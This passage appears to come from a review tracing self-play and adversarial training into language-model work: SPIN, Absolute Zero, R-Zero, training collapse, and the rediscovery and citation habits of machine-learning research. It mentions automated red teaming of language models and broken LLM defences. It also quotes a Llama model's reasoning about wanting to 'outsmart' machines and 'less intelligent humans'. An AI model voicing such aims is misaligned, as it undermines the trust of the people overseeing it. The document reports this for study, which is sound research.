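| Wallace and colleagues (2026) | adversarial training, Perez's study, the 2023 attacker population, Liu's method |

Joint training therefore descends from adversarial training and self-play, although no single paper documents the full lineage. The fields also share researchers. Liu and colleagues thank Marc Lanctot, who co-wrote the AlphaZero paper and led the 2017 work on policy-space response oracles. Milad Nasr, one of GPT-Red's authors, was also lead author on the October 2025 study that broke twelve language-model defences.

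The influence of coevolution research is harder to establish. Liu and colleagues write of attackers and defenders that "co-evolve", but neither their paper nor the papers on the two later methods cite the research on competing populations that began with Hillis. *ACEA* (2026), which groups several such methods together, mentions a long history of co-evolution but traces it to self-play in games.

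GPT-Red's many defenders serve much the same purpose as the varied opponents in AlphaStar's league. Wallace and colleagues don't cite the league. They report that the attacks became less varied when they first tried a single defender, so they may have come up with using many defenders on their own. They may instead have adapted the idea from the 2023 population of attackers, which they list among the work most similar to theirs.

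## Self-play in the training of language models

The rules of chess determine who wins when a program plays itself, but there is no such rule for deciding which of two emails is better written. Researchers who applied self-play to language models therefore had to find other ways to judge the results. Some start from a collection of good answers and train the model to distinguish them from its own. Others use word games with fixed rules, or programming tasks that a computer can check by running the code.

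### Telling the old model from the data

The best-known method of the first kind is SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. It starts with a model that has already trained on example questions and answers. In each round, the current model writes its own answer to every question. A copy then learns to tell these answers from the examples, and replaces the old model as the opponent in the next round. The copy's loss is

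$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\log(1+e^{-m})\right],\qquad m=\lambda\log\frac{p_{\theta}(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_{\theta}(y'\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)}$$

*x* is the question, *y* the example answer and *y*′ the old model's answer. *p*<sub>θ<sub>t</sub></sub> is the frozen old model, *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the copy in training, and λ controls how far the copy moves. At the start of a round the two models are identical, so *m* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If λ is 1 and training makes the example answer twice as likely and the old answer half as likely, *m* rises to 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.22.

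In SPIN, the discriminator's score is the first logarithm in the formula, which measures how much more likely an answer has become under the new model. The same network is therefore the discriminator in one round and the generator in the next, whereas a GAN has a separate discriminator. As in a GAN, the game ends when the generated answers match the data.

Chen and colleagues proved that ideal training makes each new model's distribution proportional to *p*<sub>θ<sub>t</sub></sub>(*p*<sub>data</sub>/*p*<sub>θ<sub>t</sub></sub>)<sup>1/λ</sup>. In the weather archive from the GAN example, 80% of days are dry, and the generator starts at 40%. With λ = 2, it reaches 62% after one round, 72% after two and 76% after three. The gains keep shrinking, and the generator's share of dry days never exceeds 80%.

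In the experiments, SPIN raised the average score of a model with 7 billion weights on six standard tests from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last almost nothing. Further ordinary training on the same data had added less than 1%. The paper describes the example answers as human, but they came from a collection of dialogues that other researchers had produced with OpenAI's models, so the experiment shows a small model catching up with a stronger one.

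SPIN is also very close to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a training toolkit, calls the two loss functions identical. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the similarity when SPIN uses this loss, but point out that SPIN needs no preference labels and runs in rounds. A single round amounts to DPO with the example answer always marked as better.

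### Why earlier GANs for text failed

Researchers tried to train text generators against discriminators soon after GANs appeared. The main obstacle was that a generator can't adjust a word slightly, the way it can make a pixel slightly darker, so the discriminator's error signal can't pass back through the choice of a word. In 2016 Lantao Yu and colleagues got around this in SeqGAN by treating the discriminator's score as a reward for reinforcement learning. Jiwei Li and colleagues did much the same for dialogue in 2017.

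These systems worked poorly. A single score for a sentence gave little indication of which word was wrong. An untrained generator wrote nonsense that the discriminator rejected at once, so the generator first needed ordinary training to predict the next word. Generators also tended to produce the same few safe sentences. In 2018 Massimo Caccia and colleagues compared text GANs with ordinary language models adjusted to favour their most probable words. At the same level of variety, the ordinary models wrote better text. Larger models trained to predict the next word were soon far better than text GANs.

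SPIN avoids the original obstacle, the need to pass a gradient through the choice of a word, because the old model generates its answers before the new one starts training. The new model only has to compute the probability of each finished answer.

### From discriminator to reward model

SeqGAN's use of the discriminator as a source of reward has a mathematical justification. In 2016 Chelsea Finn, Paul Christiano, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine connected GANs with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. A common version assumes that people produce behaviour *x* with probability *e*<sup>r(x)</sup>/*Z*, where *r* is the unknown reward and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. If the generator produces *x* with a known probability *q*(*x*), the discriminator can take the form

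$$D(x)=\frac{e^{r(x)}/Z}{e^{r(x)}/Z+q(x)}$$

Learning to recognise the examples then means learning *r*. If the generator is trained to raise log *D* − log(1 − *D*), its objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[r(x)-\log q(x)\right]-\log Z$$

which is the reward plus a bonus for variety. This discriminator has the same form as the classifier in noise-contrastive estimation, so in the weather example *e*<sup>r</sup>/*Z* is again the true share of each kind of day.

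The reward models used to train chatbots are closely related to discriminators. They learn from pairs of answers and estimate the probability that people prefer the first as *e*<sup>r₁</sup>/(*e*<sup>r₁</sup> + *e*<sup>r₂</sup>), where r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If the first answer always comes from a set of examples, the second comes from the chatbot, and the example is always labelled as preferred, the reward model is a discriminator.

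SPIN needs no separate reward model. If *f* is the reward and the new model is penalized, with weight λ, for drifting from the old one, the best new model is proportional to *p*<sub>θ<sub>t</sub></sub>*e*<sup>f/λ</sup>. Solving for *f* gives, up to a constant, λ log(*p*<sub>θ</sub>/*p*<sub>θ<sub>t</sub></sub>), which is the score in SPIN's loss. Unlike a reward model trained on people's preferences, which can favour the machine's answer when it is better, SPIN always favours the example.

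### Word games with a rulebook

In some word games, a program can determine exactly who won by looking for a particular word. *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (2019) introduced one such game, Adversarial Taboo, in which an attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly. The attacker may not say the word. If the word is "kettle", the attacker might ask how the defender makes tea. The defender wins by announcing the correct word and loses by announcing a wrong one, and the game is a draw if time runs out.

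Five years later, *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) had language models play this game against themselves. The winner of a game of Taboo can be determined exactly, but this was useful only if the training also improved other skills. *SPIRAL* (2025) reports that self-play on several zero-sum text games improved reasoning broadly across different models. In its experiments, self-play kept improving the model, while training against a fixed opponent failed.

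Other evidence is less favourable. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) found minimal improvement when the objective was strictly competitive, because models overfitted to playing themselves, even though in theory self-play is most promising in zero-sum games. Models improved much more when the players shared some or all of their goals. The paper also cites earlier work in which self-play caused models to drift away from language that people could understand, which a program that checks only for "kettle" would not detect. *GameSmith* (2026) uses synthesised games instead of existing ones, which gives a model less opportunity to specialise in one set of rules.

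### Setting tasks that a computer can check

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both write programming tasks and solve them. As the proposer, the model writes a short program and an input. A computer runs the program twice, and if both runs give the same output without an error, the program, input and output become a task. As the solver, the model receives some of these and has to supply the rest.

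Suppose a program doubles each number in a list and adds up the results, so that 1, 2, 3 gives 12. The solver may have to predict the 12, or find an input that produces it. The computer checks the answer by running the program, so a list containing only 6 would also be correct. In a third kind of task, the solver sees several inputs and outputs and has to write the program.

The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

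$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to the hardest task that the solver gets right at least once. R-Zero, another method from 2025, uses a formula that peaks at *s* = ½, which is 1 − 2|*s* − ½| before a penalty for repetition. The table compares the two formulas for eight attempts.

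| Successful attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

R-Zero has no computer to check the answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Its *s* therefore measures how much the solver's answers agree, and a mistake the solver makes consistently counts as success.

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on programming and mathematics problems that people had written, none of which they used in training.

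| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

Absolute Zero's 7-billion-parameter Coder model scored 50.4, ahead of the 48.6 scored by the best rival of its size, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. But that rival had started from the plain version of Qwen2.5, from which Absolute Zero reached only 46.8. A method that used curated problems also beat Absolute Zero on Llama, scoring 20.5. The results show that self-made tasks can nearly replace curated ones, and that performance depends heavily on the starting model.

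Training the proposer added little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the run that started from the plain model scored 1.4 points lower. They also reported a worrying line from the Llama model's reasoning, about wanting to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One such passage is weak evidence of what the model would do, but nobody had reviewed the tasks it was learning from.

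### Gains that stall

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) asked whether Absolute Zero teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. They gave each model many attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

Suppose a model solves one problem on 10% of attempts and another on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 60% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 30%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the old model would solve about 93% of such problems and the new one only half. Chae and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in models with 3 and 7 billion weights. The trained models solved more problems than the originals when given few attempts and fewer when given many, though the difference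 at many attempts was not statistically significant.

They also argue that self-play can't produce solutions to which the original model gave zero probability. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. In another test, they replaced Absolute Zero's reward with one that peaks at a 50% success rate, like R-Zero's, and final accuracy fell by 2%, so R-Zero's success probably has other causes.

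Longer runs can make a model worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran several methods, including SPIN, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, for 15 rounds on a model with 4 billion weights. With every method, the model improved, levelled off and then declined. With R-Zero, its accuracy on a single attempt peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. Its accuracy with eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, so the model could no longer find some solutions it had found before.

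They also compared the methods using the same starting models, which the original papers had mostly not done. The table gives the average score over ten tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Method | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 43.3 |
| SPIN | 39.5 | 45.6 |
| Absolute Zero | 41.4 | 47.2 |
| R-Zero | 43.2 | 48.3 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 47.4 | 52.8 |

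One method for deciding when to stop self-play training fits a small language model to the text from each round and measures how well it predicts the next round's text. Training stops when the new text is no longer harder to predict, because there is probably little left to learn. This rule uses no test answers, and it raised average accuracy across older methods from 39.0% to 46.3%.

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to poor filtering. Its models collapsed irreversibly without a filter on the tasks that enter training, regardless of the reward. When the solver's reward was not based on the true answers, basing the proposer's reward on them even sped up the collapse.

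In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found another cause. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on 3,323 mathematical statements, using the proof checker Lean to verify its proofs. A task-setter wrote easier problems related to the unsolved ones. When it was rewarded only for difficulty, its problems became needlessly complicated. More than 80% ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original statements. Lean could not filter these problems out because it checks only whether a proof is correct, not whether the problem is worth proving.

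Bailey and colleagues added a guide, a frozen copy of the model that scores each problem for relevance and clarity. The problems stayed simple, but the share of statements the system was on course to solve rose only from 65.5% to 67.1%. Relating new problems to unsolved ones mattered more. With neither this nor the guide, self-play was no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

The full system solved almost 10% of the 1,346 statements that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. This is some of the best evidence that self-play can take a model further than other training would. The system also solved more statements than a model with 671 billion weights, but the smaller model had about 1,600 attempts at each statement and the larger one had four.

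Theoretical work offers some hope that progress can last longer. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, proved that the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially if theorems are well enough connected. They too had to deal with task-setters that drift towards artificial complexity, and they proposed favouring more diverse theorems to counter this.

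### Alice, Bob and PowerPlay

Programs that set themselves tasks are older than language models. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) split one agent into two, Alice and Bob. Alice moves through a maze, perhaps switching on a light, and stops. Bob then has to repeat what she did or undo it. If Alice takes *t*<sub>A</sub> steps and Bob takes *t*<sub>B</sub>, their rewards are

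$$R_A=\gamma\max(0,\,t_B-t_A),\qquad R_B=-\gamma t_B$$

where γ sets the scale. Suppose γ is 1 and they have 30 steps between them. If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob takes 12, she gets 7. If he fails, he has used the remaining 25, and she gets 20. But if she takes 15 steps and he fails, she gets nothing. Alice therefore does best with the simplest task that Bob can't yet do. In the version where Bob repeats her actions, the task is always possible because she has just done it. Running the program gives the same assurance in Absolute Zero.

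Schmidhuber's *POWERPLAY* (2011) had set a stricter test. Its system searches for a new task together with a change to the solver. It accepts the pair only if the old solver fails the task, the changed solver succeeds, and the changed solver can still do every earlier task. The last condition rules out the forgetting that Wang and colleagues observed, but checking it can take a lot of computing time.

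PowerPlay requires proof that the solver has learned something, whereas Absolute Zero rewards difficulty before any learning takes place. Rewarding difficulty resembles the noisy-television problem in artificial curiosity, because a needlessly complicated theorem stays difficult without teaching the solver much. Zhao and colleagues say their reward is meant to capture improvement, as Schmidhuber's remedy did, but they measure only the success rate.

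### Lineage

The newer papers trace self-play to different origins.

| Paper | Earlier work it cites |
|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2017) | Samuel, TD-Gammon, artificial curiosity, GANs |
| Chen and colleagues (2024) | Samuel, TD-Gammon, AlphaZero, GANs |
| Zhao and colleagues (2025) | PowerPlay, asymmetric self-play, AlphaZero, GANs, SPIN |
| Bailey and colleagues (2026) | Samuel, TD-Gammon, AlphaZero, asymmetric self-play |

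SPIN descends from board-game self-play and GANs, and its inventors credit both. It also revives the attempt to train text generators against a discriminator, but the paper cites none of the text GANs that tried this. The paper does not cite noise-contrastive estimation either, although SPIN closely resembles the version that uses each trained model as the noise for the next.

The word games come from the 2019 paper, which the 2024 study credits with the rules. They are also a revival, made possible by models that could hold a conversation.

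Absolute Zero descends from asymmetric self-play, which Zhao and colleagues name as a source of similar rewards. They trace self-play itself to Schmidhuber's work in the early 2000s, more than 40 years after Samuel's checkers program, so by "self-play" they evidently mean programs that invent their own tasks. Their method contains none of the three tests in Schmidhuber's PowerPlay, so they probably credited it as a forerunner without building on it.

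Sukhbaatar and colleagues knew Schmidhuber's work on curiosity, but their discussion of related research doesn't mention PowerPlay and calls a 2013 study by Baranes and Oudeyer the closest to their own. They probably reached the idea of a task-setter independently of PowerPlay, though they were working in a tradition that Schmidhuber had helped to start.

Discriminators and reward models are formally linked, but this doesn't show that chatbot training came from GANs. Paul Christiano co-wrote both the 2016 paper on that link and a 2017 paper on learning rewards from human preferences, so at least one person knew both lines of work.

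## How often ideas in machine learning are rediscovered or renamed

The table takes one link from each of the nine cases, from the earliest known form of an idea to a later one.

| Earliest known form | Later form | Years between | Relation | Did the first later paper cite it? | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program (1959) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 58 | Descent, partly revival | Yes | A deep network learns from a tree search |
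| Artificial curiosity (1990) | GANs (2014) | 24 | Probably independent | No | The generator learns to match a collection of data |
| Fictitious play (1949) | Hall of fame (1997) | 48 | Probably independent | No | Evolving populations face saved champions |
| Spam that evades filters (2004) | Adversarial images (2013) | 9 | Independent | No | Invisible changes that fool many networks |
| Refereed games (1988) | Debate (2018) | 30 | Probably independent | No | A human judge, and debaters trained by self-play |
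| Economists' rival persuaders (1986) | Debate experiments (2018) | 32 | Probably independent | Not established | Tests with judges who make mistakes |
| Interactive proofs (1985) | Prover-verifier games (2021) | 36 | Descent | Yes | The verifier learns too |
| People paid to provoke chatbots (2019) | Red teaming by language models (2022) | 3 | Descent, partly renaming | Yes, a 2021 collection | A model writes the attacks |
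| GANs for text (2016) | SPIN (2024) | 8 | Revival | No, though it cites GANs | The opponent is the model's older self |

Five of the nine links are probably independent rediscoveries, in which the later researchers usually started from a different problem. The Montreal group wanted to generate images, Rosin and Belew wanted to stop evolving populations from forgetting, and Szegedy's group wanted to know what networks learn. But researchers sometimes do know about earlier work in a distant field. Anil's group took prover-verifier games from complexity theory and acknowledged the source.

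The age of earlier work doesn't explain much about whether later researchers cite it. AlphaGo Zero's team cited Samuel's checkers paper 58 years after it was published, while Szegedy's group didn't cite papers on spam filtering that were only nine years old.

A missing citation counted as evidence for several verdicts of independence, so we would expect the last two columns to agree. Two rows also end in the same 2018 paper on debate.

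### Why the table gives no rate

Five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ideas recur in machine learning, because each case is in the table only because somebody had already noticed a connection between an old idea and a newer one. This excludes methods with no forerunner and methods whose forerunner nobody has found. Most of the later methods are also famous, and a rediscovery that added nothing would probably not have become famous.

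Whether an idea counts as rediscovered also depends on how abstractly we describe it. The idea behind GANs dates from 1990 if it only requires two networks with opposed objectives, and from 2010 if one of them must also imitate data. If that network must start from random numbers, the idea dates from 2014 and isn't a rediscovery.

One way to count rediscoveries is to fix a rule in advance. *Re-inventing Willis*, which traces a family of statistical models, counts a rediscovery only when "the same America is discovered in the same way". Two models that describe the same phenomenon with different mathematics therefore count as two discoveries. Even under this rule, almost everything in its table was discovered at least twice. Bienaymé and Cournot described branching processes, a model of how families grow or die out, in the 1840s, and the table lists six later rediscoveries. But the table is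 a collection of known cases, so it doesn't show how often ideas in general are rediscovered.

### Multiple discovery in science

Sociologists call a discovery that several people make independently a "multiple". In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150. Merton and Elinor Barber later studied 264 in detail, mainly to learn how scientists react when others make the same discovery first. Of the 36 multiples from before 1700, 92% led to a strenuous dispute over priority. The figure was 74% in the first half of the nineteenth century and 33% in the first half of the twentieth. Merton thought scientists might be getting used to the idea that others were working on the same problems.

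*Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) also quotes Merton's proposal that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception". On this view, almost any discovery would have been made by several people if the first instance had not become widely known. A list of multiple discoveries can't test this because it contains no singletons for comparison.

Nor did Merton think that repeated discoveries were necessarily wasted effort, since each one gives an overlooked idea another chance to be heard.

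The largest such list, by Dean Simonton, has 1,434 multiples and took a decade of searching by hand. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to automate the search. They took 12,564 influential papers that had displaced their own most-cited reference, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the old one. They counted papers that displaced the same reference as versions of one discovery. For example, Church's 1936 paper and Turing's 1937 paper both displaced Gödel's 1931 paper.

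In Merton's mathematical model, discoveries occur independently, so very large groups of co-discoverers should be extremely rare. Li, Lin and Wu found more large groups than this model predicts, both in their own data and in the older lists. Some ideas evidently attract many discoverers, perhaps because an earlier result has made the next step obvious.

This method finds people who built on the same well-known paper, but it is much less suited to finding forgotten work. Szegedy's group cited nothing on spam or security, so there may be no shared reference to connect the two literatures. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) has a similar limitation. Of the 80 papers its authors annotated, 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries, but all 34 mention their counterparts, so the discoverers already knew of each other's work.

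### How far back researchers cite

Another approach is to measure the age of the works researchers cite. If they cite older work less and less, they may also be missing more of it.

*Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined about 71,500 papers on language processing. About 62% of the works these papers cited had appeared in the previous five years, and only 17% were more than ten years old. The share of citations going to work at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014, then fell to 17.5% in 2021.

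Much of that fall comes from longer reference lists, which grew by 42% over the same seven years as researchers cited many more new works. A typical paper with 20 references in 2014 would have cited six old works, and its 2021 counterpart would have cited five among 28 references.

In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) compared about 300,000 papers in 15 fields from 2013 to 2022. They attribute the trend toward citing newer papers to the growth of the field.

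| Field | Average age of cited work, 2013 | Average age of cited work, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 10.9 years | 6.2 years |
| Machine learning | 10.9 years | 7.6 years |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 years | 14.2 years |
| Partial differential equations | 14.9 years | 17.2 years |

The age of cited work fell in all four AI fields studied, but mostly held steady or rose in slower-growing fields. Submissions to the main language-processing conferences grew fivefold over the period, or about 20% a year.

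Growth alone could explain why a field's references are mostly recent. Suppose researchers choose their references at random from the past 20 years of papers. If the field stayed the same size, 25% of the references would come from the latest five years. If it grew by 20% a year, 61% would, because most of the papers would be recent. Singh and colleagues found almost exactly that share. The match is partly luck, since the field didn't grow at a constant rate, but the calculation shows that citing mostly recent papers doesn't necessarily mean researchers are neglecting old work.

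Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *Citation Amnesia*. They sampled papers from 20 fields over 43 years and found that the share of citations to older work had recently declined in many of them, including psychology and mathematics. The share fell most in natural language processing, by 12.8% from its peak, compared with 5.5% in machine learning. They argued that the decline remained after adjusting for the number of papers.

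Their adjustment is doubtful, however, because it divides the average age of citations by the logarithm of the number of papers published. If a field kept citing work that was ten years old on average while its output grew from 1,000 to 10,000 papers a year, its adjusted age would fall by 25%. The measure therefore can't rule out growth as the cause.

Wahle and colleagues have better evidence from computer science, where the number of papers and the age of their citations both rose between 2000 and 2010 and moved in opposite directions only in the following decade. So growth doesn't always make citations younger. Online search may have raised the age of citations in the earlier decade by making old papers easier to find.

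Neither side measures rediscovery. Singh and colleagues say that nobody can measure forgotten knowledge directly, because an expert has to judge which old papers were relevant and good. Citation age can suggest that the risk of missing earlier work is rising, but it can't show how often researchers miss it. For example, Mądry's group raised the average age of its paper's references by citing Wald's work from 1945, but left out the more closely related classifiers of 2006. The spam papers that Szegedy's group missed were too recent to count as old work in these studies.

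### Research proposals written by language models

Language models now write research proposals, which researchers can check against the literature more systematically than they can question human inventors. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, had 13 experts examine 50 documents written by models. They told the experts to assume each was plagiarised and to look for the source. A document scored 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and 4 if much of the method combined two or three earlier papers without credit.

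The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents a 4 or a 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the source papers' authors, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. The team could not reach the authors in most of the other six cases. One proposal both copied and renamed an idea, calling its central object a "resonance graph" where the source had a "weighted adjacency matrix". Reviewers in an earlier study had seen that proposal and missed the source, probably because they were scoring novelty and not searching for copies.

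Finding the source was also the hard part for software. Gupta and Pruthi had a model disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 89% of the copies when given both the proposal and its source, but 51% when it had to search for the source first. Two other tools, tested on 36 of the proposals, detected none.

The 24% figure applies to models from 2024, and the experts expected to find plagiarism. More importantly, the study had no human-written proposals for comparison. *IdeaTaste* (2026) makes that comparison, with 1,136 documents in each group. Proposals from a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, repeated earlier literature less than human papers from 2026 did. But human researchers often continue their own earlier projects, which they would normally cite, and this raises their overlap. Low overlap also doesn't rule out copying in the proposals that do overlap.

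*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that misattribution is built into the way language models generate text, whatever their users intend. It starts from evidence that models reproduce passages from their training data and infers that they reproduce ideas too. This is plausible, but the paper does not estimate how often it happens.

People may also repeat the models' ideas. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model write 3,000 proposals based on 30 recent papers. Another model compared the proposals with papers from before and after March 2026. In 407 proposals (14%), at least one contribution appeared in the later papers and none in the earlier ones. The people who published the later papers had presumably never seen the proposals. The figure depends on a model's judgement and on a search of only the eight most similar papers from each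 period, but it fits Merton's view that once a field is ready for an idea, several people will discover it.

The same team tested the novelty checks that automated research systems use to reject old ideas. Checks that caught more of the disguised copies also tended to reject more of the ideas that people later published. The team's own check, which compares proposals one claim at a time, did much better, catching 97% of the copies and rejecting only 1.5% of the later-published ideas. But in the test on copies, the source was always among at most 20 candidate papers, so the test barely measured whether the check could find it.

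A system that finds the source of an idea still has to describe honestly what its own proposal adds. *RINI* (2026) studies how proposals describe their additions when an earlier paper has already established part of the method.

### Finding forgotten solutions

The same models can help people find forgotten work. The best evidence comes from mathematics, where the website Erdős Problems lists questions posed by Paul Erdős and marks each as open or solved. Its labels can be wrong because solutions are scattered across decades of journals. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that GPT-5 helped them find published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved, and notable partial results on ten others.

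A later project used AI to screen 700 conjectures that the site listed as open, and human experts checked the results. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, the project settled 13 of the conjectures. Five of the solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight were already in the literature.

The survey's figures from a public register of AI work on these problems come closer to a rate of rediscovery than anything else here. AI produced a result with little human help on 81 problems. For 24 of them, about 30%, people later found comparable earlier work that nobody involved had known about. Nobody has found such work for the other 57.

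That doesn't measure how often ideas are rediscovered in mathematics, let alone in machine learning. Problems solved decades ago may be easier than the rest, so AI would solve more of them. The model may also have been trained on the old solution, which would make its result closer to Merton's cryptomnesia, or forgotten borrowing, than to independent rediscovery. The proof alone may not show which it was.

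The other 57 may have precursors too, since failing to find a precursor doesn't prove that an idea is new. In January 2026 the AI system Aristotle proved Erdős problem 728. A forum member who had found earlier solutions to other problems apparently solved by AI looked for one to this problem and found nothing. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) notes that this doesn't rule out an earlier solution.

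### One word, several ideas

Searches for earlier work depend heavily on terminology, and machine learning researchers use terms carelessly. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticised this in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) and divided the misuse of language into three kinds, which *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises.

A suggestive definition gives a technical concept a name that already has an everyday meaning. "Reading comprehension" was once a grand challenge for AI, but came to mean accurate predictions on particular sets of questions. Researchers can then appear to have solved a hard problem when they have only used its name for an easier one.

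A term becomes overloaded when it already has a technical meaning and researchers start using it for something else. "Generative model" used to mean a model of how probable different data are, but people now use it for almost any system that produces realistic output. That includes GANs, which can't be used to answer some of the questions that the older models could. "Covariate shift" means that the inputs change while the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. One very popular paper used it for any change in the inputs, and by 2018 that paper came first in a Google Scholar search for the term.

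Lipton and Steinhardt use Marvin Minsky's term "suitcase word" for a word with several meanings that may have little in common. Their example is "interpretability". Two papers on it can seem to discuss the same thing while their authors have different goals.

"Debate", "self-play" and "red teaming" have each been used for unrelated ideas, so anyone tracing ideas by name would find false connections. Renaming hides real connections, since a search for only "evasion" or only "adversarial examples" could miss half the work on the same subject.

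Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that the field's rapid growth was partly to blame, because newcomers who don't know the established terms are more likely to redefine them. They called this speculation, and added that experienced researchers, including themselves, made the same mistakes. If they are right, growth makes older papers harder to find, as well as filling reference lists with recent ones.

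### A study that could estimate the rate

A study could avoid the table's main flaw by starting with papers instead of known connections. Researchers might randomly sample 300 papers that introduced a method at the large machine-learning conferences of 2022. They would describe each method without its name or field, at three levels of detail: its purpose, the arrangement of its parts, and its exact training step. Each level would give its own rate, and readers could choose the one that matches what they mean by "the same idea".

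Language models and experts from neighbouring fields would then search for forerunners, following Gupta and Pruthi's instruction to assume that one exists. A second group of experts would confirm or reject each match. To decide whether the later idea in a confirmed match came from the earlier one or was a rediscovery, the researchers would check the first public draft and the reviews, and ask the inventors.

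The search would miss some forerunners, so the researchers would need to know how many. They could mix in papers with a known but obscure forerunner and see how often the searchers found it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues have already collected 160 possible examples from conference reviews in which a reviewer pointed to earlier work. If *c* is the share of sampled papers with a confirmed unacknowledged forerunner, and *s* is the share of planted forerunners that the searchers find, the estimated rate is

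$$r=\frac{c}{s}$$

Suppose the searchers find unacknowledged forerunners for 45 of the 300 papers, or 15%, and find 60% of the planted forerunners. The estimated share of papers with unacknowledged forerunners is then 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%, with a margin of about seven percentage points from sampling alone. This estimate would probably still be too low, because the planted forerunners, which somebody has already found once, are likely to be easier to find than the ones everybody has missed.

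## What rediscovery costs and gains safety research

We cannot measure the harm of rediscovering old ideas just by counting how often it happens. A team that reinvents a method in a week loses a week, but may understand the method better for having built it. To argue that rediscovery slows AI safety research, one must show that earlier work contained usable results, that later researchers did not use them, and that the delay mattered. The third is the hardest to show because it depends on what would have happened if researchers had read more.

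### Did the lost years matter?

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, although work on refereed delegation had dealt with computationally limited provers in 2011. Brown-Cohen and colleagues drew on this older literature in 2023, so the theory of debate may have lost five years. But it is hard to name anything else that was delayed as a result. The main obstacle, the obfuscated arguments problem, does not come up in refereed delegation. A lack of theorems did not hold up the experiments either, because the language models of 2018 were too weak to argue a case, and the teams that trained debaters in 2026 used little of the theory available by then.

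Automated red teaming is a better example of avoidable work. Researchers who evolved competing populations in the 1990s already knew the value of varied opponents. The GPT-Red team tried a single defender before using many. If nobody on the team knew the older work, reading it might have saved them a step. But they found the fix within the same project, so the delay was probably short.

The three premises come closest to all being true for image defences. The attacks that broke defensive distillation in 2017 relied on ideas that Biggio's group had used in 2013. Anyone who knew the PDF experiments could have tried those ideas as soon as the defence appeared.

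The later failures are different because researchers knew by then that a stalled attack is weak evidence that a defence works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the inventors had tried to test them adaptively. Carlini's *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?* describes new defences that worked mainly by making gradient attacks fail, the same flaw behind many of the 2018 failures. Their inventors knew about this flaw and argued at length that they had avoided it, but they were wrong in every case.

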